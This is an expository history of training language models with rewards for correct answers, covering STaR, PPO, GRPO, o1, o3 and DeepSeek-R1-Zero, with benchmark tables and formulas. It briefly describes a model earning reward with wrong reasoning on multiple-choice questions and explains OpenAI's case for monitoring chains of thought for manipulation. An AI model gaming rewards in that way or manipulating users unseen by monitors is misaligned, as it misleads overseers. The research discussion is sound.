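On multiple-choice questions, a model could earn the reward with wrong reasoning. In one example, it had to find the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The model multiplied the diagonals wrongly and got 172, which wasn't an option, then chose C. The correct answer was C, 198, so it earned the full reward. When Galactica wrote its solutions in words, reinforcement learning on questions like this brought almost no improvement over supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the options and asked for a number, reinforcement learning again did better for Galactica, at 45.2% against 40.1% for supervised fine-tuning.

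Here too, the solutions showed no tendency to get longer. In the one example whose development the researchers showed, the model's program became shorter as it became correct.

### Does the algorithm matter, or the reward?

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison of the period in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, using Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They compared PPO, expert iteration (the general name for loops like STaR's) and return-conditioned training, in which the model learns from steps labelled good or bad and then has to write steps that fit the label "good".

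They varied the reward as well. The default was 1 for a correct final answer. Some runs added rewards for intermediate steps that matched a reference solution, and others used scores from an outcome reward model. These are the results on GSM8K for models that had first learned from human solutions:

| Training | One answer, 7B | One answer, 13B | Pass@96, 7B | Pass@96, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
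| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| PPO, final answer only | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| PPO, with rewards for matching steps | 43% | 50% | 71% | 81% |
| PPO, with outcome reward model | 46% | 51% | 79% | 83% |
| Return-conditioned training | 45% | 51% | 73% | 83% |

The simplest method did best, and no kind of reward made much difference. Rewarding the model for matching steps in the reference solution slightly hurt performance, probably because it encouraged copying. A reward model sometimes sped up learning but barely improved the final score.

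The gains were much larger for models that had not seen the human solutions. With two worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5%, and PPO on final answers raised this to 32%. The larger model went from 3% to 41%. By training on final answers, a model could therefore learn most of what it would have learned from thousands of written solutions, at least on problems this easy.

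Havrilla and colleagues asked why the methods all plateaued at about the same level. They ran PPO for 4,000 updates, but it reached its best accuracy after only about 60,000 sampled solutions. Pass@96 also stopped rising early. Expert iteration reached a pass@96 of 80%, compared with 72% for supervised fine-tuning, but much of that gap arose because the supervised model had trained too long on too few solutions. A model with half as much supervised fine-tuning had a pass@96 of 76%.

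The researchers attributed this to limited exploration. A model learns only from the solutions it writes, and pretraining largely determines which solutions it is likely to write. A model needs pretraining to find any correct solutions, but the pretrained model kept sampling the kinds of solution it already knew, whichever algorithm or reward the researchers used. They thought further progress depended on getting models to explore more.

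This account fits Havrilla and colleagues' results, but GSM8K was a poor benchmark for finding new strategies. Its problems are short, and the larger model could already solve 84% of them within 96 tries. Havrilla and colleagues speculated that one technique that had failed might do better on harder problems with more steps.

Researchers also disagreed about the algorithms. *Agent Q* (August 2024) describes filter-and-fine-tune methods as tending to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning.

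### More reliable, or more capable?

DeepSeek's first published attempt, described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), started from a stronger model, which had 7 billion parameters and was already trained on a great deal of mathematics. DeepSeek trained it further on about 144,000 questions with GRPO, a new algorithm that it later used to train R1. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers of at most 1,024 tokens.

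Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. Scores also improved on Chinese mathematics tests that the reinforcement learning had not covered.

In DeepSeekMath, the reward came from a trained reward model rather than directly from the answer key, so it was not a clean test of answer-only rewards. In side experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found that GRPO did better than fine-tuning on correct answers, and better still with process rewards, where the reward model scored each step.

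DeepSeek found that the training improved the results of majority voting over many answers to each question, but did not improve pass@k. The model had become more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce, but it did not solve a wider range of problems. DeepSeek concluded that the gain did not seem to come from better "fundamental capabilities". It suggested that this might be because it had taken all its questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage and used a simple sampling method.

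Singh and colleagues, by contrast, had found that pass@k rose for every k they tested, although usually most for a single answer. The results may differ because their PaLM 2 model came straight from pretraining, whereas DeepSeek's had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The figures from Havrilla and colleagues show the same pattern. PPO raised pass@96 from 22% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model straight from pretraining, but only from 76% to 80% after light supervised fine-tuning. Some of the apparently new ability may therefore be what light supervised fine-tuning would have taught anyway. The dispute returned in 2025 with much stronger models.

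### Could models correct themselves?

A long chain of thought helps only if the model can detect its own errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this ability in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again.

GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89.0% after a second review. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on the full test. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it made a change, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. On CommonsenseQA, one review cut its score from 75.8% to 38.1%, because the wrong options often look plausible and the request to find problems pushed the model towards them.

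Huang and colleagues showed that some earlier researchers who reported successful self-correction had used the answer key to decide when to stop. If the review ends as soon as the answer is right, the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Having several copies of a model debate one another was less accurate than taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

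Some of the loss came from the wording of the request. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point when it was asked more neutrally to verify its answer. But none of the wordings that Huang and colleagues tried improved on the first answer. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disagreed with their conclusion.

These tests asked models to review their own work, which nobody had trained them to do. Still, the result was discouraging for anyone who hoped that rewarding correct answers would produce self-checking. Such a reward can strengthen only behavior that already appears in the samples, and if most revisions make an answer worse, training will discourage revising.

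### The evidence by August 2024

The table gives one main result from each training trial. A dash means no figure.

| Trial | Model | Token limit per answer | Amount of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | — | 46 rounds of up to 7,912 updates | GSM8K: 3.1% to 10.7% |
| Singh and colleagues | PaLM 2-L, size unpublished | — | 3 rounds | MATH: up 6.3 points, to 41.9% |
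| Luong and colleagues | CodeLlama, 7B | 700 | About 140,000 updates on small batches | GSM8K: 43.6% to 53.3% |
| Havrilla and colleagues, PPO | Llama-2, 7B | — | 4,000 updates | GSM8K: 41% to 44% |
| *DeepSeekMath* | DeepSeekMath-Instruct, 7B | 1,024 | — | MATH: 46.8% to 51.7% |

Readers of these results could reasonably have concluded that rewarding correct answers works, and that it mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve some of the time. Reinforcement learning also seemed to be a way to make a small improvement at the end of training. The model that DeepSeek built on had scored 12.5% on MATH before its extra mathematical training. More pretraining and supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning added the last five points. Better data would have seemed a good way to spend a fixed budget.

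None of these trials combined a strong model, hard problems, long answers and sustained reinforcement learning, so they left open how far the method could go. Most of the models were small, and most of the problems needed only a few steps of arithmetic. The known length limits were too short for a chain of several thousand tokens. Singh and colleagues used a large model and harder problems, but ran only three rounds of filtering.

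The researchers mostly looked to other methods for the next advance. Luong and colleagues proposed process rewards to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. Havrilla and colleagues hoped methods such as Tree of Thoughts would produce richer exploration. DeepSeek planned to try tree search and better process reward models, although it noted that about 20% of the step labels in OpenAI's dataset were wrong.

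## September to December 2024: OpenAI's o1 and the guesses about how it worked

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME with one attempt at each, compared with about 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. None of the published trials of training on correct answers had produced a gain like that on problems this hard. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning and the model's long chain of thought, but did not say what it had rewarded. For the rest of the year, people outside the company tried to work out how o1 worked, and several settled on process rewards and explicit search, the two ideas most researchers had favoured since 2021.

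### Two curves and a set of scores

OpenAI published two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, with one sampled answer per problem. One shows accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computation used to think about each question. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes accuracy in the second plot as growing at a constant rate with the logarithm of the computation. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the computation by the same factor.

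The training curve differed more from earlier work, in which accuracy had soon levelled off. OpenAI had found some way to keep accuracy rising as training continued.

OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The scores below are for a single answer, except the Codeforces ratings, for which the model could make ten submissions per problem.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
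| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science): physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond: chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond: biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

(The 12% for GPT-4o comes from the text of the announcement. The appendix gives 9.3% for one answer and 13.4% for a majority vote over 64.)

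The gains were largest in subjects that involve calculation or code, where a program can most easily check an answer. When people compared anonymous responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks mainly about language. One would expect this if OpenAI had trained o1 mostly on problems with verifiable answers, although MMLU left little room for improvement anyway.

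OpenAI's highest scores still depended on choosing among many answers. A majority vote over 64 answers raised o1's AIME score to 83%, and re-ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The company also entered a version with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Using test cases and a learned scorer to choose the submissions earned 213 points, whereas choosing them at random would have earned 156. OpenAI was clearly still building learned scorers, and readers could reasonably suspect that one of them had helped train o1 or was running inside it.

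### What OpenAI kept back

The announcement does not describe the reward, the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. It includes a few complete chains of thought as examples, but OpenAI decided to show users only a summary of each chain, written by the model.

OpenAI gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought from users. It also made a safety argument. If a model's chain of thought is legible and faithful to its actual reasoning, the company can monitor it for signs that, for example, the model is manipulating the user. OpenAI thought this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so it could not train the chain to comply with policies or please users, and it did not want to show users an uncensored chain.

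That suggests OpenAI was not grading the chain for tone or politeness, though it could still have been grading the steps for correctness.

Another clue came from users' anecdotal reports, mentioned in *Late o1 thoughts* (Irpan, 2024), that o1's summaries broke into Chinese or Sanskrit at random. Irpan, an AI safety researcher, speculates that o1 was under pressure to fit its thinking into a limited number of tokens, and that nothing kept that thinking readable. A model trained to imitate human solutions would have little reason to switch languages this way.

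OpenAI disclosed slightly more about o1-mini, a smaller model that cost 80% less than o1-preview and scored higher on the AIME. Hongyu Ren, one of its developers, said at an event on OpenAI's forum in October that the company had given extra weight to reasoning data in o1-mini's pretraining, then trained it with the same large-scale reinforcement learning as o1. So the method also worked on a smaller model, though it may have depended on suitable pretraining.

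Earlier leaks also influenced how people read the announcement. In November 2023, during OpenAI's leadership crisis, reports described a project called Q*. According to a leak quoted in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, its model could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. The name hinted at search because it resembles A*, a well-known search algorithm. Q* is also a standard symbol in reinforcement learning for the value of the best action. The project was later called Strawberry, the name used in The Information's *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*.

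### What the researchers had expected

Some of the people behind o1 had done the best-known work on verifiers and step rewards. OpenAI's list of foundational contributors includes Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Hunter Lightman. Lightman was the lead author of the 2023 paper for which people labelled 800,000 solution steps, and had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics.

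In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled that the team had built several specialised systems for mathematics. Then a model trained with the new method, after various fixes, scored higher than all of them. Its chains of thought also looked different. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach. Lightman had long waited to see a model backtrack, and had come to think that a model that only predicts one token after another never would.

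Cobbe and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2021, and LeCun had made a stronger version in 2023. Lightman had evidently found the argument persuasive until the model's output contradicted it.

Brown came to the question from games, having built programs that play poker. Brown pointed out that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably weaker than the best humans if it had to move at once. But it used that time for Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't work in poker, so Brown wanted a more general way for an AI to think for longer. The team discussed at length how to get a language model to backtrack, notice its mistakes and try other approaches. Eventually they tried simply having the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and those abilities appeared almost by themselves. Lightman remembered that Brown asked several times during the project why they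 didn't let the model think for longer, and that the model got better each time they did.

Brown said OpenAI's leaders had been convinced that something in this direction would work and kept investing after early setbacks, but that the path was never clear. Ilge Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI more than five years earlier to work on robotics, said the approach had not seemed obvious "for the longest time".

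Giambattista Parascandolo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, said at the forum event that in an early test he asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop had sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46. When told to think first, it worked through the multiplication and got the correct answer, 322. But prompting could not make the model think robustly or for very long, and there was little text to teach it how, since people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo said many people had hoped reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning.

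The general idea was familiar inside OpenAI for about three years before it worked. When someone at the forum event asked about failed experiments, the o1 researchers said there had probably been hundreds. Asked about a first "aha" moment, one of them remembered a "very smooth" improvement in which the model gradually checked its work more, rather than a breakthrough like the one Lightman described. The two memories are compatible, because a researcher can be startled on first reading a chain of thought that has been changing slowly for weeks. But both come from the team that succeeded, were shared for publicity soon after the launch, and leave out most of the failures.

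### Four suspects

That autumn, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell University assembled the public evidence about o1 in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. They started from a sentence in OpenAI's announcement, which described a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to think productively with its chain of thought in a "highly data-efficient" process. They inferred that the training signal came from problems with verifiable answers, that the extra test-time computation took place within the stream of tokens, and that OpenAI had used a limited set of problems. They assumed that the finished product was a single model that had learned to reason without copying experts.

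Their list of "suspects" had four entries:

| Suspect | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains, keep those with the right answer, and train on them | Extremely simple; had worked before | No evidence that it teaches correction or planning; wastes computation |
| Process rewards | Use scores for partial chains to guide sampling, then train on the successful chains | Guidance during a solution is effective | May not be enough for planning; the writer and scorer have to merge into one chain |
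| Search, as in AlphaZero | Search over steps with a learned guide, train the model and the guide on the results, and repeat | A famous success in games; can use more training computation | Complex; costly to keep many partial chains open; OpenAI's comments and the rumours pointed elsewhere |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, find a correction that succeeds, and train on the whole text | Teaches correction; leaves a single model at test time | Complex; little evidence |

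Guess and check is the STaR loop from 2022. The objection to it fairly described the published results, although the answers in those trials were too short for much correction.

Learning to correct was the least familiar of the four, and Rush and Ritter identified two ways it could fail. The model might learn to ignore the failed attempt and write a good solution after it. Or it might learn to fix the mistakes in the training examples, which could differ from the ones it makes itself.

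One version of this idea adds search during training. A program runs a tree search on a training problem and records everything it tried in order, including the dead ends. The model then trains on this transcript. At test time, it writes a single chain full of abandoned attempts without an outside program. This possibility made it much harder to work out how o1 was trained, because readers could tell from its published chains that it wrote one continuous text, but not whether OpenAI had used search to teach it.

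### Lambert's first answer

Nathan Lambert was then training open models at the Allen Institute for AI. In a September post on the newsletter Interconnects, he concluded that OpenAI had rewarded o1 for each step of its reasoning during training. He also thought that o1 searched while answering, by writing several candidates for each step, rating them and continuing from the best.

One of Lambert's reasons was the price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1-preview, the same as the launch price of Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3 Opus. It charged $60 per million output tokens, including the hidden ones. Lambert thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o, so the price had to cover some other computation. Generating and rating several versions of each step would explain it.

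He also thought that, to draw the test-time plot, OpenAI seemed to need a way to set how much computation the model used. The number of candidates per step would be a more natural setting than the length of an ordinary chain, because the model determines when a chain stops.

Lambert's third reason was that o1 recovered from its mistakes. Language models were known to stick with an error once they had made it, and he thought it would be extremely hard for a model to correct itself without something to grade its steps.

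An OpenAI representative had said that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", which seemed to rule out a separate search program. Lambert reconciled this with his theory by supposing that one network both wrote the steps and scored them, though he said that not all of this was certain. The price was weak evidence, since a company with no competitors can charge what it likes, and the third reason assumed what o1 had put in doubt.

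### Lambert's second answer

Lambert changed his mind in December, after watching Rush's lecture. His Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) concludes that OpenAI could have made o1 with no search at test time and no rewards for intermediate steps.

OpenAI could have produced the test-time curve without a setting that controls how long the model thinks. It could have sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by number of tokens, and calculated the accuracy of each group. If the groups with longer answers were more accurate, the curve would rise. Each group would need enough answers to every question, since otherwise the long answers might come mainly from the hard questions and the comparison would be unfair.

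Lambert now thought the main reward came from checking outcomes on a large and varied set of mathematics problems, code with tests and instructions with checkable constraints. Reinforcement learning is itself a kind of search, because the model tries different things and is rewarded for what works. It doesn't require a program to divide the text into steps and branch from them, which is awkward to do with ordinary language.

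His theory still included some supervision of the reasoning. He suspected that when o1 got a training problem wrong, other language models found where its reasoning had gone wrong and wrote a next step for it to continue from. He admitted that this was close in spirit to process rewards, and thought OpenAI might have used real process rewards to create the first training examples. Even his simpler theory had more parts than the recipe DeepSeek published a month later.

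A reader commented under the post that they had changed their mind in the opposite direction. In September the reader had concluded that o1 wrote a single chain, because OpenAI called it a model and the examples showed only one line of thought. Lambert's first post then convinced the reader that a hidden search was quite possible.

### Self-checking in Tülu 3

Lambert also had some evidence from the Tülu 3 models, which he and colleagues at the Allen Institute released in November 2024 with a full description of their training. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, to training that rewards a model when a program confirms its answer. The usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trained a reward model on people's preferences between answers. RLVR kept the same objective but replaced the reward model with a checking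 function, and it used PPO for training.

The paper presents RLVR as a simplified form of existing methods such as STaR. The team used it as one stage in training a general-purpose assistant, applying it to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program could check. It improved the model's scores on targeted tests such as GSM8K without harming its other abilities. The published results looked much like those of earlier trials.

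The team let some runs continue for much longer than was useful for a general assistant. In those runs, according to Lambert's December post, the models began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. The reward depended only on the outcome, not on whether the model checked its work.

This was the first public hint that answer-only training could produce the behaviour OpenAI had described. But it was an anecdote in a newsletter, with no count of how often the phrases appeared and no test of whether the checks found any errors. Lambert called the behaviour very weird. He thought the remaining problem was to continue such training while keeping the model coherent across a wider range of tasks.

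### The Fudan roadmap

Other researchers still expected o1's method to be more elaborate. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, set out a plan for reproducing o1. A developer would first teach a model humanlike habits, such as checking its work, and then design a reward. Next, the developer would use search to generate good solutions and train the model on them, repeating these two steps as in the training of AlphaGo Zero.

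They thought OpenAI had more likely used a process reward model than one that scored only outcomes, because long chains of reasoning need supervision along the way. They believed search was crucial in training too. They argued that chains this long allow so many possible texts that plain sampling may be too inefficient at finding good ones, so OpenAI had probably used tree search or picked the best of many samples.

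They made a different and better-argued guess about how o1 worked at test time. They thought it revised its answer in sequence within one chain, using its own evaluations to guide the revisions. The published examples looked like that, and a tree search over such long chains would take a great deal of computation. They also pointed out that searching too hard for answers that a learned reward model scores highly can make the answers worse, as Snell and colleagues had found. Since o1 kept improving with more computation, it was probably not relying on a reward model at test time.

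Zeng and colleagues did not extend this argument to training, although a learned scorer has the same weakness there. They expected OpenAI to guide the search during training with outside checks, such as running code or verifying calculations. Their survey of existing search methods lists twelve that use Monte Carlo tree search with language models, which suggests how much work had gone into that approach by the end of 2024.

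### Copies and rivals

Copying o1's output was easier than copying its training. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University used distillation, collecting tens of thousands of long chains from o1 through OpenAI's API and fine-tuning a base model on them. This model scored higher than o1-preview on the AIME. OpenAI did not reveal the raw chains, so the training text was presumably reasoning that o1 had written out in its visible answers.

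This showed that a model could learn the style of long reasoning by imitating a fairly small number of examples, but not where those examples could come from without o1. The group called this a "bitter lesson" and warned that relying on distillation could leave researchers without the skill to work things out from first principles. Zeng and colleagues made the related objection that the teacher's ability limits what the student can learn.

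Within three months, other companies had reasoning models similar to o1. By December, Willison (2024) could list QwQ from Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and a model from Google. Lambert listed two more from smaller companies, although he considered OpenAI's the most robust by far. These models counted somewhat against the theory that o1 depended on an intricate system that only OpenAI could build, but outsiders could learn little from a preview model about how its developer had trained it. DeepSeek did not explain its method until January 2025.

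### o3 and the last guess of the year

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024. o3 scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, missing one question, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* (2024) reported. Its Codeforces rating was 2,727, compared with 1,673 for o1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the best earlier models had solved 2%.

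OpenAI's o3 restarted the argument about search with its results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. François Chollet designed it to test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives o3's score as 75.7% within the competition's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on the public training puzzles. Willison estimated that running the larger configuration on one set of puzzles had cost over $1.1 million.

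Because o3 used so much computation, Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought while answering, in a way "perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search". But he said outsiders could only speculate.

Repeated sampling is a simpler explanation for most of the computation. The cheaper configuration drew 6 samples per puzzle and the expensive one drew 1,024, about 171 times as many. That accounts for almost the whole difference in computation, so the extra money went to more attempts, with no sign of a deeper search within each one. OpenAI still needed some way to choose among the 1,024 answers, but a majority vote can do that without tree search.

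OpenAI's staff also described a simpler method. On the day of the announcement, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote in a thread, which the blogger Zvi reproduced, that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up reinforcement learning further. Lambert took the same view of o3, and a chapter title in Interconnects' *(Voiceover) OpenAI's o3* includes the phrase "still no tree search".

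McAleese's statement is the clearest from that period, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a separate program steers o1 while it answers. It does not specify whether the reward came at the end or at each step, or whether OpenAI had used search to prepare training data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted that the company had not explained in detail how the model worked.

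The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the one tested on ARC-AGI. The company said it had increased both the training computation and the amount of thinking by about another factor of ten, and that performance was still clearly improving.

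## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 show a working recipe

On 22 January 2025, two Chinese companies posted papers containing much of what OpenAI had not disclosed about o1. *DeepSeek-R1* described two models, R1-Zero and R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) described a model from Moonshot AI. Both companies rewarded final answers and let the model write a single long chain of thought, and both matched o1 or came close to it on the AIME. Neither used process rewards or tree search in its successful training.

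R1-Zero is the more informative experiment because DeepSeek gave it no example solutions to imitate after pretraining. DeepSeek's longer account in *Nature* in September 2025 adds the training settings, the cost and the results of each stage.

### The model, the prompt and the reward

DeepSeek started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 37 billion of them.

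A base model may continue a question with more questions, so DeepSeek put each problem into a template. The template begins with a short description of a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through a user's question and then answers it, putting the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The problem follows as the user's question, and the model writes the assistant's reply.

In the template, DeepSeek asked the model to reason but did not ask it to reflect or to try particular strategies. DeepSeek wanted to see what the training produced without such help.

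The reward had two parts with equal weight:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward came from the fixed checks described earlier. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a marked box so that a program could find it. The format reward depended only on whether the reasoning was between the right tags, so nonsensical reasoning would also have earned it.

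DeepSeek's reasoning dataset had about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, and were much harder than the word problems in most earlier trials. The logic questions included the Game of 24, which researchers had used in 2023 to demonstrate tree search.

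Checking code is only as reliable as the tests used. For 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs to generate test cases. DeepSeek threw out the cases that correct submissions failed, then selected cases that exposed incorrect submissions.

### How GRPO turns a group of answers into an update

For each question $x$, Group Relative Policy Optimization samples a group of $G$ answers, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

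$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards, which is the baseline described earlier, and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary.

Take the earlier example of a model that gets a question right 4 times out of 16, and suppose it always uses the tags correctly. The format reward is then the same for every answer and cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. Other results give these values:

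| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 or 1 | 0 | — | 0 (nothing learned) |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect, as does a rare failure on an easy one. As with the simpler rule, the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 answers fail. The formula would then give zero divided by zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator to make the advantage zero.

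The advantages go into the objective that training tries to maximise. In the notation used so far, it is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_i\Big)\right]$$

with

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - 1$$

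The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over questions from the training set and over groups of answers to them. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model as it was when it wrote the answers. They differ because DeepSeek collected 8,192 answers at a time, split them at random into 16 portions and made one update with each portion. By the last portion, the model had already changed 15 times.

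The ratio $\rho_i$ measures that change. If it is 1.2, the current model is 20% more likely to write answer $i$ than the old one. On the first update from each batch, the ratio is 1. Apart from the term with $\beta$, the gradient is then the basic policy-gradient rule with the advantage in place of the reward.

The function $\text{clip}$ keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a good answer is $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was, making it more likely brings no further gain, and a similar limit applies to making bad answers less likely. This stops the model from changing too much in response to one batch. A low $\varepsilon$ can also prevent useful learning. In training R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a probability could rise elevenfold before the clip took effect.

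The last term, $D_i$, is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero if both models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. Its weight, $\beta$, was only 0.001 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. So R1-Zero could move far from its starting point as long as it did so gradually, whereas the penalty in the 2024 trial by Luong and colleagues tied the model to its starting behaviour.

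GRPO doesn't use PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the language model. This saves a lot of memory and computation.

The choice of algorithm may matter less than it seems. DeepSeek compared the two on MATH with a model of 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with $\lambda$, which controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions, at a common default of 0.95. With $\lambda$ at 1, it nearly matched the other algorithm. The direct weight of the final reward on a token written $n$ tokens earlier is $\lambda^n$, and $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so at 0.95 the training signal for most of a long answer comes from the value model's predictions. PPO also usually applies its penalty for drift at every token, which may discourage long answers.

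### The run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 questions. That makes about 5.3 million answers, only two and a half times as many as Luong and colleagues had generated with a much smaller model. But R1-Zero's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 after step 8,200, while Luong and colleagues had limited theirs to 700.

R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised the final score to 86.7%. (The January version of the paper gave a final pass@1 of 71.0%.) OpenAI's o1 had scored 74.4%. R1-Zero was weaker at programming, with a Codeforces rating of 1,444.

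R1-Zero's improvement on MATH came mostly from the hard problems. It soon got over 90% of the easier ones right and stayed at that level. On the hardest of the five levels, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%, and on the next hardest from about 78% to 95%. Earlier trials had mostly levelled off within a few rounds, but R1-Zero kept improving on problems it had often failed at the start.

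The model may have seen the 2024 AIME questions in training, because the test took place before DeepSeek's pretraining data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with the test questions, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. R1, the later model, solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which was written after the pretraining data ended, so memorised answers can't explain much of that score. On the same test, o1 solved 80% and GPT-4o about 13%.

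As R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward gave no credit for length. When DeepSeek raised the limit on response length at step 8,200, length and accuracy both jumped, presumably because some responses had been cut off before reaching a boxed final answer and so had received no reward, however good their reasoning.

The run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $202,000. This excludes pretraining and the earlier experiments on smaller models.

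### "Wait"

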